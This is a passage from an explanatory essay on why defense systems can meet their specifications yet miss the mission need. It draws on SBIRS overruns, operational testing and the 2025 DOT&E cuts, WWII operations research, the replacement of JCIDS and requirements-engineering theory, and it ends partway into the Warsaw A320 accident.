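Some good evidence for this case comes from the Young panel, which listed the erosion of government skill as only one of five causes of the overruns. The other four were putting cost before mission success, unrealistically low estimates, uncontrolled growth in requirements and poor practice by contractors. The panel found that most programs already had a predictable cost growth of 50 to 100 percent when the contract began. Bidders had a reason to be optimistic, because incumbents, who knew what the work really cost, had lost more than 90 percent of recent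 competitions.

Satellite programs also overran before 1994. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) says that most of those the Pentagon had pursued over several decades cost more and took longer than planned. Officials told GAO that the Pentagon started more space programs than it could afford, which pushed managers to underestimate costs and promise too much. In 1998 the Air Force delayed the geosynchronous SBIRS satellites by two years to pay for other priorities, and the program office and the contractor spent 25 of the first 60 months on replanning. A detailed design specification would not have prevented these problems.

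But the defender can't treat the loss of oversight as a coincidence, because Perry ordered less oversight in the same memorandum. A buyer who specifies performance probably needs more engineering skill than one who specifies a design. Anyone with a sieve can check the size of walnut pieces, but officials who buy a missile-warning satellite by its performance have to judge, years before launch, whether a half-finished design will work. SBIRS High passed its critical design review in August 2001 with 50 percent of its drawings complete, compared with GAO's benchmark of 90 percent for a stable design.

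The record supports a fairly firm conclusion that total system performance responsibility was a mistake when the government was also losing the people who could check the contractor's work. It supports a much weaker conclusion about performance specifications in general, because the government did not also buy a SBIRS to a detailed design for comparison.

### How standards came back

The Pentagon began to restore standards before the Young panel met, when it approved an interim regulation for major programs on 4 January 2001. Gregory Saunders, who directed the Defense Standardization Program Office, wrote that the previous edition had scarcely mentioned standards, but the new one had them "peppered throughout", in areas such as systems engineering and system safety.

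Saunders gave interoperability as the main reason. Two radios can each meet a performance requirement for range and still be unable to exchange a message because their makers chose different signals. Only a shared design can solve this problem. The regulation therefore told program managers to identify the agreements with allies that applied to their equipment. Saunders admitted that this would be extremely difficult because no complete and current collection of the agreements existed.

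By 2005 the Pentagon was also shifting from total system performance responsibility to stronger government management, according to GAO. The Young panel's one-year review found that space programs were improving, Jablonski reported in *Report shows space programs improving*, an article for the Air Force's own news service. That was an early finding, and SBIRS still faced years of delay.

About a decade after Perry's memorandum, the Pentagon dropped the waiver rule, reasoning that program offices had absorbed its intent. They can now cite a detailed military specification without a waiver. The Defense Logistics Agency's *Supplier Support Frozen Website* lists both detail specifications (MIL-DTL) and performance specifications (MIL-PRF) for military food, including a 2020 detail specification for filled bakery items and a 2023 performance specification for food pouches. The Pentagon still issues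 performance-based requirements, including one for a cereal bar, the Department of Defense's *Recovery Bar, Cereal Crisps, Packaged in a Flexible Pouch, Shelf Stable* (2026). Current practice is closer to choosing the right form for each purchase than to following Perry's strict order of preference.

### Choosing the result

A performance requirement for one firm is often a design decision by the firm above it. A 2-kilometre sweep width is a performance requirement for the sensor contractor, which can meet it with a camera or a radar. But the rescue service only needs the sea searched. Four small drones, each with a sweep width of 1 kilometre and a speed of 130 km/h, would sweep an effective 1,560 square kilometres in three hours, more than the 1,500 required. Yet each drone would fail the requirements for sweep width and speed.

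A buyer who wanted to leave the design open would therefore require the 1,500 square kilometres and say nothing about sensors or speed. That only moves the problem to the prime contractor, who still has to give each subcontractor a number, and that number can mislead the subcontractor as badly as one from the government.

A top-level performance number can also be wrong. In April 2002 a group of Pentagon experts concluded that the SBIRS High design would not fully meet four of its 140 operational requirements in certain scenarios. These included predicting where one demanding type of missile would land and counting the missiles in an attack. Program officials replied that the requirements were poorly written, defined or described, and set about rewriting them, seeking waivers or negotiating with the users. They may have been right about the wording, but the requirements specified results,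 as Perry wanted, and program officials were still arguing about what they meant six years after the program began.

A contractor can also deliver the stated result and still leave users with a product that works badly, as the Air Force found with the camera system on its KC-46 tanker. The legal division of risk does little to help users. Under a fixed-price performance specification, the sensor firm carries the risk of falling short of 2 kilometres, but the rescue service keeps the risk that 2 kilometres on a calm day was the wrong thing to ask for, so it will have to pay for a sensor that also works in rough water.

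## The case for judging a system by its mission

If 2 kilometres on a calm day was the wrong requirement, the rescue service will probably find out when its crews start missing people in rough water. Military testers and operations researchers, who use data and mathematics to advise the people running an operation, want the buyer to find out earlier. They argue that test results for the parts can't show that a system meets the need, so someone has to send ordinary crews to attempt the mission in realistic conditions and count how often they succeed.

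### From the mission down to the fuel tank

*Technical Measurement* (Roedler and Jones, 2005), a guide for engineers and buyers, separates measures of the mission from measures of the equipment. A measure of effectiveness (MOE) describes how well a solution, whatever its design, achieves its purpose in the environment where people will use it. A measure of performance (MOP) describes a physical or functional attribute of the system, such as speed, payload or range. A technical performance measure describes one element inside the system, and engineers track it against a planned value.

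| Measure | On the rescue aircraft | When engineers learn its value |
|---|---|---|
| MOE | The chance P of finding the person within three hours | After many searches by ordinary crews |
| MOP | Sweep width W, search speed v, time on station t | When a prototype flies |
| Technical performance measure | Fuel-tank volume, or the smallest temperature difference the camera can detect | From the first drawings onwards |

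Engineers get the lower-level figures earlier and more often, but each one covers less of the problem. Roedler and Jones illustrate the levels with an imaginary satellite that must serve for eight years. It needs four orbit corrections a year and a final manoeuvre equivalent to three more, so it must carry enough propellant for 35 corrections. With the chosen thrusters, that takes 17.5 litres, and the team tracks the volume available for the tank. Then tests show that the thrusters are less efficient than planned. The tank can still hold 17.5 litres, but that much propellant will no longer last eight years.

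Engineers can estimate an MOE from lower-level figures at any time, and Roedler and Jones expect them to do so throughout development. But an estimate covers only the conditions included in the calculation. The estimate of 0.80 for the rescue aircraft left out rough water, where the chance was only about 0.55.

A key performance parameter (KPP) is a measure that the buyer singles out as essential. If the system misses the minimum value, called the threshold, the buyer may reassess or cancel the program. Roedler and Jones suggest asking in advance whether the sponsor would be willing to do that. They say that KPPs usually come from MOEs, and in their satellite example, service life is both. But a buyer can also pick an MOP. If the rescue service made the 2-kilometre sweep width a KPP, the four small drones could be cancelled even though together they search enough sea, while the aircraft would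 pass even though it finds only 68 percent of people over a year.

### Guns on merchant ships

Early in the Second World War, aircraft seriously damaged many British merchant ships in the Mediterranean, and the British began fitting some ships with anti-aircraft guns. The guns were expensive, other units needed them, and there was little time to train their crews. *Methods of Operations Research* (Morse and Kimball, 1951) describes an argument over the guns that went on for nearly a year before anyone analysed the records of attacks.

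The guns at first seemed a waste, since the attacking aircraft had been lost in only about 4 percent of attacks. But the purpose of the guns was to protect ships, so the analysts compared ships that fired with ships that had no gun or did not use it. In low-level attacks, firing reduced a ship's chance of sinking from 25 percent to 10 percent, according to *OR in the Atlantic*, an account of the work on the history blog Naval Gazing. Dive-bombing attacks gave similar results. Even when gunners missed, their fire spoiled the pilots' aim. Over 100 low-level attacks, the guns would have brought down about four aircraft and saved about 15 ships. Morse and Kimball report that the analysis settled the argument in favour of the guns.

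The comparison was not an experiment, and surprise could explain part of the gap. Some ships may not have fired because the attack surprised them, and a surprised ship is probably easier to sink whether or not it has a gun. The measure also leaves out what the same guns might have achieved elsewhere, which was half of the original argument. Even so, the number of ships sunk is relevant to the decision in a way that the number of aircraft shot down is not.

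Analysts nearly made a similar mistake by concluding that convoy size made no difference, because German submarines sank about as many ships per attack from large convoys as from small ones. But the Allies cared about the share of all crossing ships that they lost. Five sinkings were an eighth of a 40-ship convoy but only a sixteenth of an 80-ship convoy, and a large convoy was only slightly easier to spot, according to Naval Gazing. The authorities increased the average convoy size.

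An MOE can also compare activities that have no performance figure in common. For example, Morse and Kimball estimated how many merchant ships British aircraft saved per 100 flights in late 1942.

| Use of 100 flights | Merchant ships saved |
|---|---|
| Escorting convoys under threat of attack | About 30 |
| Hunting submarines in the Bay of Biscay | 4 to 5 |
| Escorting all convoys, threatened or not | About 3 |
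| Bombing submarine bases | About 1 |

These estimates rest on rough assumptions, such as how many ships a submarine would have sunk in a month if it had been at sea instead of in port. But a commander could not have ranked the four uses by comparing bomb loads or search speeds.

### What crews do with the equipment

Merchant ships could also carry nets, hung from booms, to catch torpedoes. The nets stopped about 85 percent of Germany's electric torpedoes and 20 percent of the other main type. Since submarines carried the two in a ratio of about 60 to 40, the nets would stop 59 percent of torpedoes that hit them. They covered three-quarters of the ship, which reduced the protection to 44 percent. This calculation, of the same kind as the one for the rescue aircraft, made a strong case for the nets. The Allies fitted them to about 600 ships.

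Morse and Kimball then give the record of 25 of these ships that submarines had torpedoed. Twelve did not have their nets in the water. Ten were using them, and the nets saved the equivalent of between three and four ships out of an expected loss of seven or eight. That is close to the calculated 44 percent, though ten ships is a small sample. The calculation had assumed that crews would use the nets, but many did not, possibly because nets slowed a ship down. Fitting them had cost about twice as much as the ships and cargoes they saved were worth, and the analysts recommended fitting no more.

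Operator skill matters as well. When US Navy patrol planes in the Pacific got poor results with a new radar bombing system in 1945, investigators looked at the training. The instructors, an average crew who had made 100 practice runs, hit the target 70 percent of the time. Student crews making their first three or four drops hit it 35 percent of the time. A manufacturer that tests with its own experts will probably measure a much higher hit rate than a squadron will get when it first receives the equipment.

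### An office outside the program

A program manager wants the program to continue, the contractor wants to be paid, and the military service wants the weapon, so none of them has much reason to look for a test that the weapon might fail. In 1983 Congress therefore created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's operational test office. The Senate approved the idea by 91 votes to 5, after scandals over the M16 rifle and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, according to a 2026 letter from members of the congressional armed services committees (Senator Warren's office, 2026). The director reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, so a program office can't edit the findings before they receive them.

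The services still run most of the trials through their own test commands. The operational test office (DOT&E) approves the test plans for the programs it oversees, observes the tests and writes an independent assessment. It must assess whether the testing was adequate. For a major program, it must also report whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat, and the law bars full-rate production until it has done so.

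A weapon is effective if typical troops can accomplish their mission with it under realistic conditions. It is suitable if they can keep it working with the training, spare parts and time they will have. A rescue aircraft that found 80 percent of the people it searched for but needed two days of repairs after each flight would be effective but unsuitable.

Suitability is also easy to measure in the wrong units. Acquisition Talk's *Problems with measures of effectiveness for test & evaluation* (2021) presents a tester's complaint about stating a missile's reliability in hours. The hours could be on a test bench, on a parked aircraft or in flight, and he doubts that anyone knows how they compare. He would rather require that 80 percent of the missiles still work fully after ten typical flights under an aircraft's wing, a figure that a squadron commander can use directly.

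### Testing across conditions

A single pass-or-fail trial either covers one set of conditions or averages over several and hides the differences between them. During the war the US Navy introduced an electric torpedo that was much slower than the older steam torpedoes but left no wake, which the Navy expected would protect the submarine that fired it. Morse and Kimball report that the steam torpedoes were 1.14 times as successful as the electric ones against merchant ships, while the electric ones were about 1.2 times as successful against large warships. Escorts of merchant convoys counterattacked just as often and as accurately whichever type the submarine had used. The recommendation was to use each torpedo against the targets where it did better, which an average over all targets could not have suggested.

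The operational test office has pressed the services since 2010 to plan trials as designed experiments, in which testers vary several conditions together in a balanced pattern. Suppose testers can fly 88 searches for a dummy and want to know whether rough water, darkness and inexperienced crews make a difference. Two settings of each condition give eight combinations, and the testers fly 11 searches in each. Then 44 searches are in calm water and 44 in rough, with the same mix of light and crews in both groups. The 88 also split evenly between day and night and between new and experienced crews, so every search helps to answer all three questions.

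If the aircraft finds 80 percent of dummies in calm water and 55 percent in rough water, and no other factor affects the result, this plan has about a four-in-five chance of revealing the difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. Simply counting successes across the same 88 searches has only about an even chance of showing that the overall rate is below the required 75 percent. If the testers flew every search on calm days, the aircraft would most likely pass.

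### Late, expensive and unfair

Program managers complain that operational testing comes late. Testers need something close to the finished product, and by then the design is fixed and much of the money has been spent. Learning that the sensor loses half its sweep width in rough water would have been far more useful before the contractor built it.

Testers blame the schedule for much of this. They could fly a prototype sensor over rough water years before the aircraft exists, if the program invited them. In December 2025 GAO found that, for the two kinds of program that account for most weapons spending, Pentagon policy largely left out practices such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly. The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations in full and five in part. Early trials don't remove the problem, though, because some failures appear only when real crews operate the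 whole system.

The expense of mission trials is harder to answer. By the random-search formula, the 88 searches would take about 160 hours over the search area, besides the cost of boats, dummies and crews. Missile trials are more expensive still, since each can destroy a missile. If eight shots out of ten hit, the usual 95 percent interval for the true success rate runs from about 44 to 97 percent. Each trial adds little information because its result is only a yes or no. Testers can learn more by also recording a continuous quantity, such as the distance at which the crew first sees the dummy. They also point out that skipping a trial can be expensive. Trying nets on a dozen ships for a few months would probably have shown how often crews left them out of the water, before the Allies paid to equip hundreds.

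Contractors also object that testers judge a system by standards that are not in the contract. The sensor contractor promised a sweep width of 2 kilometres, delivered 2.1, and then reads in an official report that the aircraft is not effective. Testers reply that people fall overboard in bad weather, whatever conditions the contract specifies. Their report does not determine payment, so the contractor could keep its money while the Secretary of Defense and Congress decide what to do about the aircraft.

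That is a fair reply about payment, but it gives testers a great deal of discretion. The rescue service asked for three rescues in four and never mentioned the weather. The aircraft passes if it is tested only on calm days and fails badly if it is tested only in rough water, so the choice of test days largely determines the result. Morse and Kimball conceded that it is sometimes almost impossible to find a usable measure that doesn't prejudge the problem. The best protection is to take the mix of conditions from records of past emergencies and agree on it before design begins. The buyer can then put the same conditions in the contract, which removes most of the contractor's complaint.

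### The 2025 cut

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the operational test office. He wrote that it performed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, and concluded that it slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. The memorandum put the saving at more than $300 million a year. A letter published by Senator Warren's office puts the cuts at about 74 percent of staff and almost 80 percent of the budget, and asks what analysis supported them.

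GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the results a year later. An appendix table shows the office's authorised civilian positions falling by about two-thirds within weeks, from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then recovering to 45 by January 2026. The letter, citing the same audit, gives a starting figure of 126, which makes the loss about three-quarters. This larger loss fits the nearly 100 civilian posts reported lost in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

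The number of programs on DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by POGO, an advocacy group that opposes the cut, notes that the Army's new rifle was among the programs dropped. Scanlon's (2026) *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that in February 2026 the list included only 15 of the roughly 110 programs on a faster route that skips some of the usual steps.

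GAO credited the reorganisation with streamlining some processes, but found that it had reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. The action officers, who assess individual programs, told GAO that they now had more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. A work stoppage on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. The officers warned of a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". This is a prediction by people whose office had just lost most of its staff, but they are also best placed to know which tests nobody is overseeing.

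Much of the harm would come from leaving the shortfalls undocumented. A rescue service that knows its aircraft finds only 55 percent of people in rough water can send two, which by the random-search formula raises the chance of finding someone to about 80 percent, while a service that has only the calm-day figure will send one. The office's earlier findings are also harder for the public to find, since all of its unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026, according to Senator Warren's office.

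## The case for fewer fixed requirements and earlier delivery

The rescue service would learn from realistic trials that its aircraft struggles in rough water, but only after the sensor contractor had spent years building to a 2-kilometre sweep width. People who hold the fourth view think the service's mistake was to fix that number in the contract before any crew had searched with the sensor. The number then went into the subcontracts, the test plan and the budget, so correcting it meant reopening all three.

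Critics of fixed requirements advise buyers to commit to less at the start. The buyer should state the problem, for example that people in the water die before anyone finds them, then give crews a first version early and revise it after they have used it. Some engineers have turned part of this idea into a method for dividing a design among teams, and reformers at the Pentagon have applied another part to how the department approves requirements.

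### A price instead of a limit

Under a threshold of 2 kilometres, a sensor that achieves 2 kilometres and one that achieves 3 count as equally good, while one that achieves 1.99 fails, even at half the price. A team whose sensor has passed also has little reason to keep improving it, since the extra work costs money.

In *Value-Driven Design* (2011), the aerospace engineers Paul Collopy and Peter Hollingsworth propose replacing the limits on components with a value function, a formula that turns properties of the whole system, such as weight, cost and speed, into one score, usually in money. The prime contractor calculates how much the score changes when a component becomes one kilogram heavier or one dollar more expensive, and gives each team those rates, which are the partial derivatives of the value function at the current design. Each team then looks for the component design that adds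 most to the score.

Suppose the prime contractor allows the sensor 100 kilograms and $2 million, and the fuel system 300 kilograms and $1 million. Each team has two designs that would perform equally well in flight. Each extra kilogram costs the rescue service $3,000 in fuel over the aircraft's life.

| Design | Weight | Price | Within its limits? | Price plus lifetime fuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
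| Sensor, light housing | 100 kg | $2.00 million | Yes | $2.30 million |
| Sensor, plain housing | 120 kg | $1.90 million | No, too heavy | $2.26 million |
| Fuel system, metal tanks | 300 kg | $1.00 million | Yes | $1.90 million |
| Fuel system, composite tanks | 260 kg | $1.04 million | No, too expensive | $1.82 million |

Each team chooses the design within its limits, and the aircraft gets 400 kilograms of equipment for $3 million. The two rejected designs together weigh 380 kilograms and cost $2.94 million. Including fuel, the rescue service pays $120,000 more per aircraft than it would have with the rejected designs, although both teams did what their contracts required.

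If the prime contractor had given both teams the rate of $3,000 per kilogram instead of the limits, the sensor team would have seen that saving $100,000 justified adding 20 kilograms. The fuel-system team would have seen that saving 40 kilograms justified spending another $40,000. Neither team would have needed to know about the other's design. The rate doesn't have to be exact, since any figure between $1,000 and $5,000 per kilogram leads both teams to the same choices.

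A good systems engineer could find this swap without a value function by asking both teams what they would do with a little more weight or money. That is easy with two teams but much harder with several hundred, especially because a team seldom proposes a design that breaks its contract.

### When the value function is wrong

Someone still has to write the formula, and it can contain the same mistake as a threshold. Suppose the rescue service can choose between the camera that passed its test in the trace matrix, which finds only 68 percent of people over a year, and a radar of the same price and weight. The radar has a sweep width of 1.95 kilometres in calm water and 1.75 in rough. On the same aircraft, it finds slightly fewer people than the camera on calm days but about 76 percent over a year in the same mix of weather.

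The 2-kilometre threshold, tested on a calm day, rules out the radar, the only one of the two sensors that meets the need. A value function that assumes calm water also favours the camera. It may do more harm than the threshold, because it rewards the sensor team for every extra metre of calm-water sweep width, while a team with a threshold would stop at 2 kilometres.

Defenders of value-driven design can reasonably answer that one formula is easier to correct than thousands of limits. Once the prime contractor adds the weather to the value function, every team's rates change. But this helps only if someone notices that the weather is missing, and the teams are badly placed to notice because they see only their own rates.

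The rates are also accurate only for small changes. If the sensor team and the airframe maker each beat their original number by 30 percent, the gains calculated from their separate rates add up to about 20 percentage points. The actual gain is about 14, because fewer people are left to find once a search covers most of the sea. The prime contractor therefore has to recalculate the rates as the design changes.

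Widening the sweep by 100 metres raises the chance of finding someone by about 1.6 percentage points, and a value function in dollars has to put a price on that increase. Many officials would refuse to set one. But a service that insists on 2 kilometres when 1.9 would save it $5 million has implicitly valued those 1.6 points at $5 million or more, without anyone having to defend the figure. This seems to be the best argument for the method, though a buyer could also learn what the extra width costs by asking for bids at several sweep widths.

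### Eight hundred days for a document

A program manager can't use any of this without the authority to trade one property for another. From 2003 until 2025, the Pentagon's main process for setting requirements was the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, or JCIDS. A military service that wanted a new capability first described the gap in an Initial Capabilities Document, and a later document set the key performance parameters and a threshold for each. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a committee of senior officers under the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the documents and approved the important ones.

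The council's purpose was sensible, because each service tends to buy for its own needs and a joint review can reveal that two of them are paying for the same thing. But the council also made thresholds hard to change once they were approved.

Bill Greenwalt, a former deputy undersecretary of defense, and Dan Patt attacked JCIDS in their report *Required to Fail* (2025). Greenwalt later wrote in *JCIDS is dead. Thank God. Here’s what comes next* that the process once took 800 days to approve a single requirements document. Of the six harms the report listed, he considered the worst to be that JCIDS "divorced needs from resources". The council could approve a need without any result, because the services went on spending their budgets as before. Commanders' requests waited while the threat changed.

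In the rescue service, this would mean that the need was perfectly documented but there was no aircraft to meet it. The criticism is serious, but the paperwork can explain only part of the delay. Eight hundred days is a little over two years, while the Pentagon's major programs are now expected to take more than 12 years to deliver a first capability.

### Ranked problems with money attached

Greenwalt was celebrating a memorandum of August 2025 that ended JCIDS. The published order, the Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), has the date 7 November 2025, and GAO also places the decision in November. Its main provisions match those Greenwalt described. (The Trump administration now calls the Pentagon the Department of War.)

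The order directed the council to stop approving the services' own requirements documents, except where the law requires it. Instead, the council must produce a list of Key Operational Problems every year. These are problems the forces share, ranked by importance, and the list doesn't name weapons to solve them. For a rescue service, an entry might be "crews can't find people in rough water", whereas the old process would have approved a camera with a 2-kilometre sweep width.

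A new office, the Mission Engineering and Integration Activity, takes the top problems to industry and runs experiments with possible solutions. It reports the results to the Requirements and Resourcing Alignment Board, chaired by the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the deputy secretary. In each budget cycle the board chooses problems from the top of the list and can recommend starting, changing or ending programs. It also recommends how to spend the Joint Acceleration Reserve, a fund that budget officials will withhold from the services' money, starting with the 2027 budget. Greenwalt sums up the incentive as "Solve this joint problem and the money is yours". But he worries that placing the experimenters in the Pentagon's acquisition bureaucracy could cut them off from the commanders who have the problems.

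The new arrangement took effect on 15 January 2026. *The Joint Force Requirements Process (JFRP)*, a set of military briefing slides, calls the ranked entries Joint Operational Problems and says 500-page requirements documents will end. The services now own their requirements. The council mainly checks whether a program will work with other equipment, duplicates something or helps with a ranked problem, and no longer needs consensus.

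Joint force commanders can also write a requirement without a service sponsor. They state a task, the conditions and the standard to reach. Stating the conditions would have ruled out the calm-day sensor test.

Urgent needs follow a shorter route. If a conflict is under way, officials have 15 days to approve the request, and the aim is to field an initial capability within a year and a full one within two. If a conflict is only expected, those periods become 45 days, two years and three years. According to the slides, "compromises in sustainability and training" are acceptable in return for speed. Operational testers would say that the Pentagon is knowingly accepting less suitable equipment, but that may well be the right choice when people are dying because they have none.

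A ranked list still needs decomposition, because someone has to turn "find people in rough water" into numbers for the sensor contractor and the fuel-system team. The order left most of that work to the services and told them to review how they do it and give program staff more freedom to trade performance for speed or cost. The Army, Navy and Air Force will therefore mostly determine whether fewer thresholds are fixed years ahead.

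### Delivering a first version

GAO has pressed for a more thorough change. Its *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (June 2026) contrasts the Pentagon with companies that are good at developing products. A Pentagon program usually fixes its cost, schedule and performance at the start. The companies reconsider theirs at least every six months, along with what users need, what the product is, what it is worth to the firm and when it should be ready, so they can drop a failing idea before spending much on it. They hold back the largest sums until they have validated the design of a minimum viable product, the simplest version that customers would find valuable, and they postpone immature technologies to later versions.

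The work runs through three overlapping cycles. Engineers first model and simulate the design, and users check whether the team has understood what they want. The team then tests physical and digital prototypes of the whole product in the environment where people will use it. Finally, it stops changing the hardware and prepares for production, knowing that it can add functions later through software. All the design, test and user data go into a shared store that GAO calls a digital thread. Engineers use it to check requirements, as they do with the trace matrix, but also to decide what the requirements should be.

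A first version of the rescue aircraft might be an existing aircraft with an existing camera, used at one lifeboat station for one winter. It might find only half the people it looked for. But the crews would learn how rough water affects the search within months, before anyone had ordered a fleet.

GAO also gives expensive examples of the opposite approach. In April 2026 the Space Force cancelled new ground control software for the GPS satellites after more than 13 years and $7 billion. The Navy committed over $3.4 billion to build six frigates before it had finished the basic and functional design, and in November 2025 it announced it was ending work on four of them. The M10 Booker, an armoured vehicle that the Army cancelled in 2025, is another program whose requirements outlasted the need.

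The Army's augmented-reality headset for infantry, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System, fits the argument less neatly. The Army has attempted three versions since 2018, which resembles iteration. But the program produced nearly 10,000 headsets of the first two versions, which do not meet soldiers' needs and will go into storage. The Army could probably have learned as much from a few dozen of each. It spent on quantity before any version had satisfied its users, whereas the companies GAO studied hold back that spending.

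GAO studied companies that it had already identified as leaders, so it can't tell how many firms followed the same practices and failed. Commercial firms also lose sales when customers are dissatisfied, a signal the Pentagon lacks. A warship is harder to revise than a phone, so GAO proposes doing the early rounds with digital models and prototypes.

### Fast programs that were not ready

The Pentagon has had a faster route, the middle tier of acquisition, since before these reforms. Programs on this route aim to produce a working prototype or field equipment within five years. Military Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026), using GAO's latest annual assessment, reports that 18 of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technology. (The 12 years in the headline is the average time to deliver a capability, not the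 delay.) Shelby Oakley, a GAO director, said that programs were using the route to develop technology instead of fielding it, and that "this is why we are not seeing capabilities fielded any faster."

The auditors found that the fast programs they reviewed were ending without anything troops could use, according to MeriTalk's *GAO*, a news report on the same assessment. An early deadline alone therefore doesn't produce an early product. The rescue service could field an existing camera within a year, but cutting paperwork wouldn't let it field a radar that nobody had yet made to work. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) proposes requiring mature technology at the start or developing the immature parts separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

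The Pentagon has made little use of the practices GAO recommends. The same assessment, *GAO Report* (Bennet, 2026), found that only one of 19 major programs had fully adopted a minimum viable product, as had only four of 23 programs on the faster route. Such limited adoption weakens the claim that iteration has failed in defense, but it also means that nobody can yet show from the Pentagon's own programs that it works.

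Staffing may limit the reforms as well. MeriTalk reports that 40 of the 48 programs GAO assessed had workforce problems, and that 37 had lost staff. A buyer who revises requirements every six months has to judge a design just as often, and the missile-warning satellite program had problems when the government had too few engineers to do that.

### What the services kept

The services have been reluctant to give up control. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* of 3 December 2026 compares each service's planned reforms with how leading companies manage their whole range of products. According to GAO, weaknesses in the old policies, including poor use of feedback from troops, contributed to billions of dollars of spending on equipment that did not consistently meet the troops' needs and timelines.

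The new plans do some of what GAO wants by letting stakeholders contribute to the decisions of portfolio managers, who oversee groups of related programs. But they do not fully adopt iterative development or give portfolio managers enough power to make trade-offs. GAO attributes this partly to hesitancy within the services and partly to the difficulty of joining requirements, budgets and purchasing, which different organisations have long handled.

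Suppose a portfolio manager at the rescue service learns that the radar works better than the camera in rough water. To switch, she would need to drop the 2-kilometre threshold, move money from the camera contract and start a new purchase. If a different office controls each of those decisions, she can't act on what she learned, and the aircraft flies with the camera. Value-driven design has the same weakness, since a rate of $3,000 per kilogram is useless to a team that still has a weight limit in its contract. GAO had already warned in its 2025 assessment that programs, including those on the route meant for speed, could become locked into rigid requirements.

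### Who checks whether it worked

Pete Newell, a retired colonel who led the Army's Rapid Equipping Force from 2010 to 2013, supports the reforms but thinks they leave out the most important part. In The Cipher Brief, he divides successful innovation into six phases: detect, define, develop, deploy, assess and distribute. He argues that the Pentagon has put nearly all its effort into developing and deploying. He says nobody measures whether equipment still works once an enemy has adapted to it, or quickly passes on what one unit has learned to the others. He says three phases have no owner, though the gaps he describes cover four.

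His unit bought equipment to counter roadside bombs in Afghanistan. By his account, the United States spent $75 billion on that problem and still lost, because the bomb makers changed their designs cheaply and faster than the army could respond. He sees the same pattern with small drones. Soldiers sometimes use $400,000 missiles to shoot down drones that cost a few hundred dollars. A new drone variant appears every week, while the American response takes months even under the reformed system.

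Newell has an interest in the remedy, since he runs a company that works on defense innovation and recommends a university program he helped create. But his reading of the reforms is hard to dismiss. The November order requires the new office to test possible solutions before the board funds them, but it assigns nobody to measure, after delivery, whether the problem has become smaller. The annual ranking might do this indirectly, since commanders could keep reporting a problem that the new equipment had failed to solve, but it wouldn't show why the equipment had failed.

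The Pentagon also has less capacity to find out why, since it cut its operational test office in the same year that it ended JCIDS. Military Times reports that the Air Force plans to begin producing a new B-52 radar after very little development flight testing. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that the Navy was the only service to disagree with GAO's recommendation that test plans include agreements for getting continuing feedback from users.

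Iteration depends on that feedback more than the older approach does. A program that fixes its requirements for 12 years can at least be held to them, but a program that expects to revise its product needs to know what to revise. If the lifeboat crews fly their first version all winter and nobody records which searches failed or the sea conditions on those days, the second version could easily be a faster aircraft with the same camera, even if the camera was the problem.

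## Why a system can meet every specification and miss the need

After a bad winter, the rescue service would have to work out where the need got lost. Depending on which of the four views it took, it would look at the trace records, the buyer's choice of design, the test conditions, or the numbers officials fixed before any crew had used the sensor. Researchers in requirements engineering, who study how to get from what people want to what a builder must do, have a more general explanation. Every specification relies on assumptions about the world that no contractor is responsible for, and some of those assumptions turn out to be false.

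### The world between the specification and the need

"Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (Zave and Jackson, 1997) explains this by separating the machine, which engineers build, from the environment, the part of the world where people will use it. Here, a requirement R is a condition that people want to be true in the environment, so it is closer to a stakeholder need than to a line in a contract. A specification S is a restricted kind of requirement. It contains enough information for someone to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment (Jackson, *The meaning of requirements*, 1997).

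The link between the two is a set of domain assumptions K, statements about the environment that must be true for the specification to deliver the need. The specification is adequate when

K, S ⊢ R

which means that R follows logically from K and S together. Engineering students now learn this as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula, the name that Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) use in their course slides, *A reference model for requirements engineering*.

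Verification checks only S, so if K is false, a contractor can satisfy S completely while R fails. The contractor is also badly placed to notice, because a good specification is meant to spare it from studying the environment. For example, a good specification should let a sensor firm design a lens without learning how people drown.

Engineers have to treat different kinds of assumptions differently. Axel van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* separates them into domain properties, domain hypotheses and expectations. Domain properties hold because of natural laws, hypotheses describe the world but may fail, and expectations are things that people or other equipment ought to do. For the rescue aircraft, "a faster aircraft covers more sea in an hour" is a domain property, "the sea is calm" is a hypothesis, and "crews fly at the planned speed" is an expectation. The buyer can partly enforce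 the expectation through training and written procedures, but has no control over the sea.

Van Lamsweerde adds the easily overlooked condition that K and S must not contradict each other. Anything follows logically from a contradiction, so an S that is impossible to meet under K would "prove" that the aircraft finds everyone.

### Nine seconds at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain with the wind partly behind it. The official accident report (transcribed by the University of Bielefeld, 1996) gives the conditions its braking devices needed to work. The ground spoilers, panels that rise from the wings after landing to destroy lift, extended only if at least 6,300 kilograms pressed on the shock absorber of each main landing gear, or if the wheels on both sides were turning at more than 72 knots. The thrust reversers, which turn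 the engines' thrust against the direction of travel, needed weight on both sides, and the pilots could not override either rule.

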